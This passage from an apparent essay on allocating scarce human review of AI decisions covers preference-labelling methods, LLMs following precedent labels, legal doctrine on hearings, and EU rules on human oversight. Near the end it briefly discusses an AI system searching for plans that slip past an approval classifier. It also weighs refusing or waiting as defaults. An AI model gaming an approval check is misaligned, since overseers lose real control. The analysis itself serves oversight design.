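Human labels are expensive, so developers face a deferral problem here as well. *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda and colleagues, 2025) treats it as routing, in which each comparison goes either to a person or to a model, and training uses the mixture. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, choose the comparisons for people in repeated rounds:

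1. GPT-4o labels every pair of answers.
2. A reward model learns from these labels, then scores each pair by how strongly it agrees with GPT-4o's choice.
3. Where the reward model agrees strongly, the label stays. Where it disagrees strongly, the software reverses the label without asking anyone. People label the least trusted of the remaining pairs.
4. The next reward model learns from the human labels, each counted several times, and from the machine labels that look most reliable. The process then returns to step 2.

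The human labels all come from a random quarter of the dataset. The last reward model then labels the whole of it.

Xu and colleagues tested this on 161,000 comparisons of chatbot answers and 93,000 comparisons of summaries. With human labels for 6% of the chatbot pairs, the reward model's accuracy on new pairs was 89.6%, compared with 74.7% for GPT-4o. On the summaries, human labels for 7% of the pairs raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0%. Each human label improved accuracy 15.9 times as much as a randomly placed one on the chatbot data, and 5.3 times as much on the summaries.

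They also trained a small language model on each set of labels. The next table shows how often a judge model preferred each trained model's answers to the original model's.

| Source of the labels | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% human labels placed at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% human labels placed by RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
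| Human labels only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The human labels had little effect unless the training gave them extra weight. In a separate test on the chatbot data, five rounds of the full method raised accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7%. When Xu and colleagues counted each human label only once and kept the doubtful machine labels, accuracy reached 75.8%. A few thousand corrections can easily have little effect when machine labels far outnumber them, so an operator who collects human rulings also has to check that training makes use of them.

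The "human" labels in these tests came from existing datasets rather than new labelling. Xu and colleagues had first reversed 20% to 25% of them because a reward model trained on all the original labels disagreed with those labels. The aim was to remove mistakes, and models trained on the reversed labels did perform better. But the change probably also made the labels easier for another reward model to predict, which would make the results look better than they should. On value questions, some of the labels they reversed may have been sincere minority opinions.

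Labeling even 6% is a lot of work for a small team. At six minutes per label, about 9,700 labels would take the reviewers in the running example 48 days. They would only do this work once, however, and a simple comparison may take less than six minutes.

### The items that gain most

Human labels help most where the machine's label is probably wrong, and those are often not the items on which the machine is least sure. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, estimate the expected error in a model's label by comparing it with the predictions of three other models:

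$$\text{expected error} = \mu(1-p)^2 + (1-\mu)p^2$$

Here $p$ is the model's probability that a person prefers the first answer, and $\mu$ is the average probability from the other three models. If all four models assign 50%, the expected error is 0.25. If the model assigns 90% and the others average 30%, it is 0.57. The second comparison should therefore get a human label before the first, although ranking by the model's own uncertainty would reverse that order.

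In simulations with invented people of varied backgrounds, Ding and colleagues acquired true labels for 20% of comparisons. This closed 75% to 86% of the gap in average performance between training on model labels alone and training on true labels alone. Choosing comparisons by the model's uncertainty closed only 40% to 49%. The gap was small, so their method improved the trained model's predictions of preferences by about half a percentage point or less over the best rival method.

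The method can also favour people whose views the model predicts badly, or any group the developer names. In one setting, doubling the weight on a tenth of the people allocated more than a third of the labels to them. The model's labels became more accurate for that group but less accurate on average. How to divide a labelling budget among people is therefore partly a question of values.

*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) distinguishes disagreement between reward models from uncertainty within each one. Several reward models each pick the best of 20 answers to a prompt. If their picks differ widely, the prompt goes to an outside judge. Otherwise, the reward models supply the label. The method discards pairs for which the individual models' probabilities are near even, roughly between 29% and 71%. In tests with up to 30,000 queries, it generally did better than three alternatives given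 the same number of queries, although the outside judge was also a reward model.

Discarding near-even pairs is sensible if they are matters of taste. But a near-even prediction on a moral question may mean that people are deeply divided, and a system that discards such pairs would learn nothing about those questions. An operator should set these pairs aside for a panel instead.

### When the ruling is wrong

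Suppose a reviewer has a 5% chance of misjudging any carer's late claim. With 300 claims a day, individual reviews would produce about 15 mistakes a day. If a single ruling decides all 300 claims and has the same 5% chance of being wrong, the expected number of mistakes is also 15, but the actual number is either 0 or 300. At 10 points per mistake, a wrong ruling would lose 3,000 points a day.

It makes sense to spend much more time on a ruling than on a single case because much more is at stake. Over 100 days, a 5% risk of losing 3,000 points a day is an expected loss of 15,000 points. If ten more hours of deliberation halved the risk, they would reduce the expected loss by 7,500 points, in exchange for 500 points. A repeated mistake is at least easier to find in an audit than many unrelated ones.

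Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, measured how far language models follow recorded decisions. They gave models a written policy, a customer's request and three past cases that were near-copies of the request. Under nine policies paraphrased from real ones, changing the three recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised the approval rate by 42 percentage points for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 33 points for GPT-5.6 Luna. Yao and colleagues chose requests that were close calls for DeepSeek, so clear cases would probably change less, though a shop most needs precedents for close calls.

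The effect was much smaller, 9 points compared with 43 in the same run, when the past cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy. A wrong precedent therefore spreads mainly to the cases it closely resembles, which are the ones it was meant to govern. Binding precedents improved accuracy in four of Chen and Zhang's five groups, but they would pass on mistakes just as reliably.

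The facts of past cases also affected the model's decisions. When Yao and colleagues removed the recorded decisions, DeepSeek approved requests 26 percentage points less often beside cases that deserved approval than beside cases that deserved denial. The request may have looked weaker next to stronger ones. The effect was about as large on requests that human annotators would approve as on those they would deny, so it wasn't a correction towards the right answer. An operator who gives past cases to a model should therefore test its decisions with and without them, even if every recorded decision is sound.

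A ruling can also rest on an opinion that the reviewer didn't really hold. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often construct answers to value questions on the spot. Removing the least consistent annotators from the data changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Before applying a ruling to thousands of cases, the operator can ask the same reviewers again some weeks later, in different words, and see whether they give the same answer.

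### When a ruling no longer fits

Rulings also go out of date. A community's norms shift as its members change, and a shop's customers may learn to exploit a generous rule. The gift ruling saves as much review time in a week as it took to make, so it is worth writing even if it lasts only a month. A ruling that needs a year to do the same is riskier. The operator can give each ruling an expiry date and keep sending a few of the cases it covers to reviewers, which would take six minutes a day for one daily gift claim.

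It is often hard to tell whether a new case falls under an old ruling. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) compares legal precedents with AI training data, since both carry past decisions over to new situations. In both fields, past decisions may support several extensions equally well. A judge then has to choose between them by appeal to justice, policy or principle. For example, a shop's ruling that a funeral excuses a late return doesn't by itself settle whether the death of a pet does too.

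Similar wording doesn't reliably show that a precedent applies. In one of Yao and colleagues' examples, a customer asked for a refund on a game after an update removed its advertised co-operative mode. The three past cases on record contained the same complaint, but each deserved denial for a reason that didn't apply to this customer, so none should have affected the decision. One concerned in-game currency, one a banned account, and one a game bought 200 days earlier. DeepSeek approved the request in none of six attempts when the past cases were recorded as "deny" and in all six when they were recorded as "approve". In one of those approvals, it cited "similar past cases".

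An operator can send doubtful matches to people, but this uses some of the review time the ruling saves. If one in ten gift claims needed a six-minute check, the checks would take three hours a day and displace reviews worth 150 points, half of what the ruling recovers. If the system decides which claims are doubtful, it may miss a new question, such as the first request to imitate a dead relative.

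## Which value questions should go unreviewed

Rulings reduce the number of value questions that need human review, but reviewers are still scarce. In the running example, 99,800 decisions a day go unreviewed. Some concern which excuses deserve a refund or what a grieving family may read, and the operator needs a defensible reason for leaving each kind to the system.

People disagree about those reasons largely because they disagree about what review is for. The ranking by expected gain is enough to decide which questions to leave unreviewed if the only purpose of review is to avoid harm, but not if the affected person also has a claim to a human decision.

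### Leaving out whatever would gain least

The case for ranking value questions like all others is that a review given to one customer can't go to another, whose loss is just as real. The operator can assign high stakes to a morally grave question, but if reviewers would decide it no better than the system, their time will do more good elsewhere. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits, the U.S. Supreme Court argued similarly that because a welfare programme has limited money, the cost of protecting people who probably don't qualify "may in the end come out of the pockets of the deserving".

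The main objection is that the ranking may be wrong in ways that matter most for value questions. People don't agree on how large some moral stakes are. The system that misjudges a case may also be the one that estimates how much a review would help, which is how the shop's 300 daily claims from carers went unnoticed.

Defenders of ranking can answer that random audits are meant to find such blind spots, and that every other policy also gives value questions a weight without stating it. They are right about the weight, which is easy to calculate for guaranteed review.

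### The price of guaranteed review

On the opposing view, some people should get a human decision regardless of how their case ranks. They might include anyone about to lose an account, an income or a dead relative's messages. People who lose these things can reasonably want a person to have heard their side and taken responsibility for the decision, even if the outcome would have been the same.

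Suppose the guaranteed class has the same mix of large and small gains as the whole stream. The next table shows what happens as the class takes up more of the 200 daily reviews and the remaining reviews still go to the highest-ranked cases.

| Guaranteed reviews a day | Points recovered | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,500 | 0 |
| 50 | 5,260 | 240 |
| 100 | 5,010 | 490 |
| 150 | 2,520 | 2,980 |
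| 200 | 30 | 5,470 |

The first 100 guaranteed reviews displace only 5-point cases. After that, each one displaces a 50-point case, so when a class grows from 100 cases a day to 150, the total displaced rises sixfold, from 500 points to 3,000. An open-ended guarantee made on a quiet day may use up the reviews needed for the most harmful mistakes on a busy one.

At 150 reviews, each guaranteed case gives up about 20 points on average. In return, the operator gains *legitimacy*, among other things, meaning that people accept its right to decide even when they lose. The affected person also gets a hearing and may mention something that was never in the file, in which case the review gains more than the system predicted.

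A guarantee can also protect people from a biased ranking. If anyone could contest a refusal and one in ten of the carers did, reviewers would see 30 of their claims a day. Those reviews would recover almost 300 points and displace other reviews worth 150. Reviewers could see the pattern on the first day, long before random audits were likely to find one such claim. This works only if the carers' appeals aren't mixed in with thousands of weaker ones.

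A strong objection to a guarantee without its own staff is that it takes reviews from people with more at stake, who didn't agree to give them up. The 150 extra reviews take 15 hours. If the wages for one review are equivalent to 1 point, an operator who can hire should pay the equivalent of 150 points in wages rather than lose 2,980. An operator who can't hire should make the guarantee narrow enough to stay within the first 100 reviews.

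### When the ranking fails one group

A ranking can recover most of the available points and still fail one group of people almost completely. Suppose a tenth of customers write in a language that the system handles badly. Their cases have the same mix of gains as everyone else's, but the system underestimates each gain by a factor of ten. Their ten 50-point cases look like 5-point cases and compete with 900 real 5-point cases for 110 review places, so on average only about one of the ten gets reviewed.

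| | Accurate ranking | Biased ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Points recovered for the minority | 550 | 60 |
| Points recovered for everyone else | 4,950 | 5,040 |
| **Total** | **5,500** | **5,100** |

The total falls by 7%, which an operator could easily mistake for ordinary variation. The minority loses almost 90% of the benefit of review, and everyone else gains slightly.

Indirect evidence suggests that this could happen in practice. Meta's employees described its AI moderation as weak outside English. If the same AI also chooses what to escalate, speakers of other languages may get worse decisions and fewer corrections. In the labelling experiments by Ding and colleagues, giving one group extra weight made the labels more accurate for that group but less accurate on average. Neither source measured how a working deferral policy divides reviews among groups.

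Letting people appeal doesn't necessarily fix the problem, because an appeal form is most useful to those who write well and know they can complain. In *Goldberg v. Kelly*, a 1970 case about welfare payments, the Supreme Court found written submissions inadequate because most recipients lacked the education to write effectively and couldn't afford professional help.

The operator can look for the problem by auditing each group separately. If 20 daily audits are sampled in proportion to the population, only two will concern the minority. After 30 days without an error, the upper limit on that group's error rate would still be 5%. With ten minority audits a day, the limit would be 1%. The operator also has to decide which groups to check, which is a value question that can't be resolved using the ranking.

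### What *Mathews v. Eldridge* weighs

Courts have had to decide for decades who must get a hearing and when. In 1972, a state agency concluded that a worker named Eldridge was no longer disabled, and the Social Security Administration told him his payments would stop. He could have a hearing afterwards, but he argued that the Constitution entitled him to one first.

The U.S. Supreme Court weighed three factors:

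1. the private interest that the decision affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take that interest away, and the probable value of further safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

In the score for ranking cases, these correspond roughly to the stakes, the reduction in error and the reviewer's time. But the Court didn't multiply them, and it added that cost alone can't settle the matter.

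The Court ruled against Eldridge. It thought a hearing would correct few mistakes, since most disability cases depend on doctors' written reports. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* it had required a hearing before the government cut off welfare, partly because those decisions drew on many kinds of information and often depended on whether an official believed a witness. By the same reasoning, a hearing is worth more on a value question that no document can settle than on a question that a medical test can answer.

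The Court designed the procedure for "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions", so a disability claimant whose case did depend on credibility got the same treatment as everyone else. A rule for a whole class is predictable and doesn't require the system to recognise exceptional cases, but some people who need a hearing first won't get one.

The two sides also disagreed about how often the agencies were wrong. Eldridge's supporters pointed out that 58.6% of appealed reconsideration decisions were reversed. The Court preferred to count reversals as a share of all denials, which gave 12.2%, or 3.3% excluding reversals at the quicker reconsideration stage. None of these figures measures the error rate. They omit mistakes that nobody appealed, and because claimants could submit new evidence, some reversals may have changed decisions that were reasonable when the agency made them.

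In *Mathews*, every recipient could eventually have a hearing, followed by review in court. The dispute was about whether payments could stop while people waited for that hearing, so the case is not a precedent for leaving people without review altogether.

### Human review in European law

European law comes closer to guaranteeing human review for certain classes of decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or significantly affects them. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the regulation's chapter on the *Rights of the data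 subject* still gives people at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

A lender that relies on one of these two exceptions can therefore automate all its decisions, but it needs enough staff to review the cases of applicants who object. The number of these reviews depends on how many applicants know about their right to human review and use it.

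The review must also be genuine. According to guidelines from the European research project PANELFIT, the reviewer needs the authority and ability to change the decision and should assess all the relevant data, including anything the person adds. If this takes half an hour instead of six minutes, the whole budget of 20 reviewer-hours covers 40 cases, and reviewing 40 typical cases would recover about 6 points.

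The duty may become narrower. A May draft from the Council of the EU (2026) would clarify that an automated decision can count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, had warned in March that the proposed changes could make automated decisions the default in employment, credit and access to services, and feared that human intervention would become a formality. The Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' agreed position on 21 October. The changes were not yet law, because negotiations can start only when the European Parliament has agreed its own position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

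Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, requires qualified staff to supervise a platform's decisions on complaints and forbids the platform to rely on automation alone. Users in the EU have made 165 million such complaints. Spending one minute of a person's time on each would take about 1,400 years of full-time work. "Supervision" may allow less time than that, and how much less determines whether the rule means that a person must consider each complaint or only that the platform must check its software.

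The EU's AI Act takes a third approach. As Besanson explains, Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems while they are in use. An overseer must be able to decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. As worded, this lets overseers intervene but doesn't require them to review every decision. Besanson suggests that operators go further in some areas and have a person review all decisions to hire, promote or dismiss, and all denials of essential services. Guaranteeing review only for denials takes less reviewer time than guaranteeing it for every decision, and still covers the applicants who are refused.

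In 2026, the EU postponed these high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in the products that Annex I covers. iubenda's *Parliament adopts the AI Omnibus* gives these dates and reports the Parliament's vote on 16 June. The Council adopted the change on 29 June, according to Digital Policy Alert.

### How the US Supreme Court chooses its own cases

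The US Supreme Court also receives far more petitions than it has time to hear. In recent years it has received roughly 4,000 a year and heard argument in about 60 cases, or 1.5%. Under the Court's Rule 10, good reasons to take a case include a conflict between lower courts on the same question and an important question of federal law that the Court hasn't settled. It rarely takes a case just because a lower court got the facts wrong or misapplied a correctly stated rule.

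The Court therefore lets some probable mistakes stand and spends its time on questions whose answers will govern many other cases. An operator could choose cases for a panel in the same way. If two reviewers keep giving opposite answers about funerals and refund deadlines, one panel decision is worth more than another dozen individual reviews. By custom, four of the nine justices can vote to take a case, so a minority can bring a question before the Court. A review team could similarly let any one reviewer refer a question to the panel.

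But the Court can be this selective partly because its petitioners have usually had a trial and an appeal already, while a customer whose claim software refused has had neither. An operator who wants to be as selective should first provide a substitute for the lower courts, such as a chance to add information and get a fresh decision from a second model.

### Giving every case some chance

If two people have equally strong claims to a reviewer's time and there is time for only one, a lottery is fair because it gives both the same chance. Choosing by order of arrival or by eloquence favours one of them for an irrelevant reason. A lottery also ensures that no one is permanently excluded from review because the system misjudges people like them, and that nobody can improve their odds by learning which words trigger a review.

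But a lottery gives each decision only a tiny chance of review. If the operator draws all 200 reviews at random, each decision has a 1 in 500 chance, and the team recovers about 30 points a day. If it reserves only 20 reviews for the lottery, the loss falls to 100 points, but each decision's chance falls to 1 in 5,000. A customer with one decision a week would then wait 96 years on average for a review, which few people would accept as a substitute for a hearing.

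A lottery makes more sense among cases that the operator can't tell apart. Filling the last 100 places by lottery from the 1,000 tied 5-point cases loses nothing, because any other choice among them would recover the same amount. Adding 1,000 cases worth 0.05 points each to the draw would lose about 250 points a day if the operator can tell the two groups apart. If its estimates are too rough for that, it has no reason to expect a loss.

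Many value questions are hard to rank by importance. An operator may be sure that deleting someone's records matters more than mislabelling a photo, but have no idea whether a family's privacy dispute matters more than an artist's complaint about censorship. Choosing at random which of those two disputes to review avoids false precision, but random choice shouldn't replace ranking where the differences are clear.

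### Refusing or waiting when no one is free

The last and strictest position is that the system shouldn't answer a question that needs human judgment when no human is available. Besanson argues that if an operator has already marked an action for escalation, the system should refuse it unless a reviewer can approve it in time. Otherwise, the escalation rule stops working when reviewers are too busy, which is when it matters most.

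It's easy to forget that refusing and waiting also have victims. Which default does least harm depends on which mistakes the operator can undo:

| Decision | If the system goes ahead | If it refuses | If it waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a late refund claim | The shop may pay a cheat and never recover the money | An honest customer goes without, but the shop can still pay later | The customer is short of money for a while |
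| Delete a customer's old records | The customer may lose them for good | The service keeps data that it may have a duty to delete | The same, for a shorter time |
| Release a dead relative's messages | The service can't take back what the family has read | The family goes without, but the service can release them later | The family doesn't know where it stands |
| Stop disability payments | The recipient may lose their home | The programme keeps paying someone who may not qualify | The same, until someone decides |

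For deleted records and private messages, refusing is usually safer. Wrongly stopping someone's benefits is different because the mistake looks reversible. In *Mathews*, the majority relied on the fact that recipients who won got full back pay. It also acknowledged that the decision after a hearing came more than a year after payments stopped. The families of disabled workers had median savings of $940. Justice Brennan noted in dissent that after Eldridge's benefits stopped, his family lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and he, his wife and their children had to sleep in one bed. Back pay after a week might have prevented this. A mistake is reversible only if it is corrected before it causes further harm, so the acceptable default depends partly on the length of the review queue.

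The default also changes how many people ask for review. The majority expected most recipients to request a hearing if payments continued until it was held. A default that favours the person affected therefore needs more reviewers.

For the same reason, the system can't hold large numbers of actions until someone reviews them. In the running example, at least 600 apparently irreversible actions a day go unreviewed. If the system held them all, at least 18,000 would be waiting after 30 days, and most would never get an answer. The people affected would in effect be refused, but without being told and with no decision to appeal.

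The operator can often do better by making the action reversible. A service can move old records to an archive for 90 days instead of erasing them, and a shop can offer store credit while a claim is pending. Going ahead is then a reasonable default. Besanson's framework needs no extra constraints where actions can be undone without loss, no outside obligation applies and mistakes in either direction are equally bad. Few value questions meet all three conditions, but a way to undo the action with little loss brings many of them closer to meeting them.

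### Sorting the questions

None of the four positions fits every value question. The ranking works well where reviewers can improve the decision, and guarantees make sense where the hearing itself matters. The table below sorts value questions by how much people disagree about them, how much is at stake and whether anyone can reverse the result.

| Value question | Example | What a six-minute review adds | Treatment |
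|---|---|---|---|
| Settled and routine | A refund after a funeral, under a published rule | Almost nothing | The system decides, with random audits |
| Contested, low stakes | A mildly rude joke in a forum | Mostly one reviewer's taste | The system applies one consistent answer |
| Contested, high stakes | A family's request for a dead relative's messages | More authority than accuracy | A narrow guarantee, with more time |
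| Novel and irreversible | The first request to imitate a dead person | Very little | Wait for a considered ruling |

The system can decide settled questions without review if it can recognise them. In the comments on Arbital's article about task-directed AI, Paul Christiano suggested that a classifier could learn to identify instructions that a person would have at least a 1% chance of vigorously objecting to. He expected it to catch most of the instructions people would actually object to, as long as nothing was searching for plans that get past it. Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that approval is a safe target, because a system under pressure to find approved plans may find an extreme one that people approve by mistake.

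Even without such pressure, 1% is a loose standard at this scale. If each of 98,900 routine decisions a day had just under a 1% chance of drawing vigorous objections, people would object to almost 1,000 of them. The operator needs a stricter threshold or evidence from audits that the typical risk is much lower.

Contested questions with little at stake should usually go unreviewed too, although reviewers disagree about them most. If moderators split evenly on whether a joke is acceptable, sending it to one of them makes the outcome depend on who is on duty. The system will at least treat similar jokes alike, and the operator can publish the system's standard and change it after complaints. If the system keeps removing one community's jokes, the combined stakes are no longer low, and the question should go to a panel.

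High stakes make the choice harder. Ranking by gain would leave the request for a dead relative's messages (case C in the earlier ranking) to the system, because a reviewer would still be wrong 45% of the time and spending the hour on it would lose a net 45 points. But the family may reasonably want someone who can listen, explain the decision and answer for it, and the score doesn't count that.

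The decision should depend on how often such requests come in. One a day would reduce what the team recovers by less than 1%, which seems a reasonable loss in exchange for a hearing. Ten a day would reduce it by 450 points, or 8%. Twenty would take all the reviewers' time, and the team would recover only 100 points in total. If more than a few come in each day, the operator should pay for separate staff or limit the guarantee to families who contest the system's answer.

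Where informed people disagree, a reviewer error rate near 50% may mean that both answers are defensible, and the family's complaint about a bad procedure could be stronger than its complaint about a bad result. A hearing can therefore be worthwhile even if the reviewer does little better than a coin toss, but it would be only for show if the reviewer just confirmed the system's decision. Reviewers should have the full hour and the power to decide either way, because a six-minute approval would neither improve accuracy nor give the family a hearing before someone with the authority to decide.

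When a question is both novel and irreversible, a reviewer's first few minutes are best used to recognise that the answer can wait. Suppose the question is whether to imitate a dead person, and a mistake loses 1,000 points. If a reviewer with six minutes would be wrong 45% of the time and a panel with two weeks would be wrong 20% of the time, the panel reduces the expected loss by 250 points. If the dead person's family loses 10 points for each day of delay, they lose 140 over two weeks, so waiting is better for them. Waiting would be worse if they lost more than about 18 points a day.

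The panel's nine hours of work also displace reviews worth 450 points, which is too much for a single request. But if the ruling applies to later requests too, and each of those avoids the same 250-point loss without a new delay, the panel's benefit exceeds the value of the displaced reviews by the third request.

While people deliberate, the system can limit what it does. In the same comments, Yudkowsky favoured a system that avoids unnecessary effects and reports any large ones it expects, so that people can check them. He thought this would be much easier to specify than the whole of human value, and he accepted that it would sometimes cause needless checks. Those checks use the same limited review hours, so the operator has to consider the budget when deciding what counts as a "large" effect. The operator should also set a deadline for the panel's answer and tell the family what will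 happen if the panel misses it.
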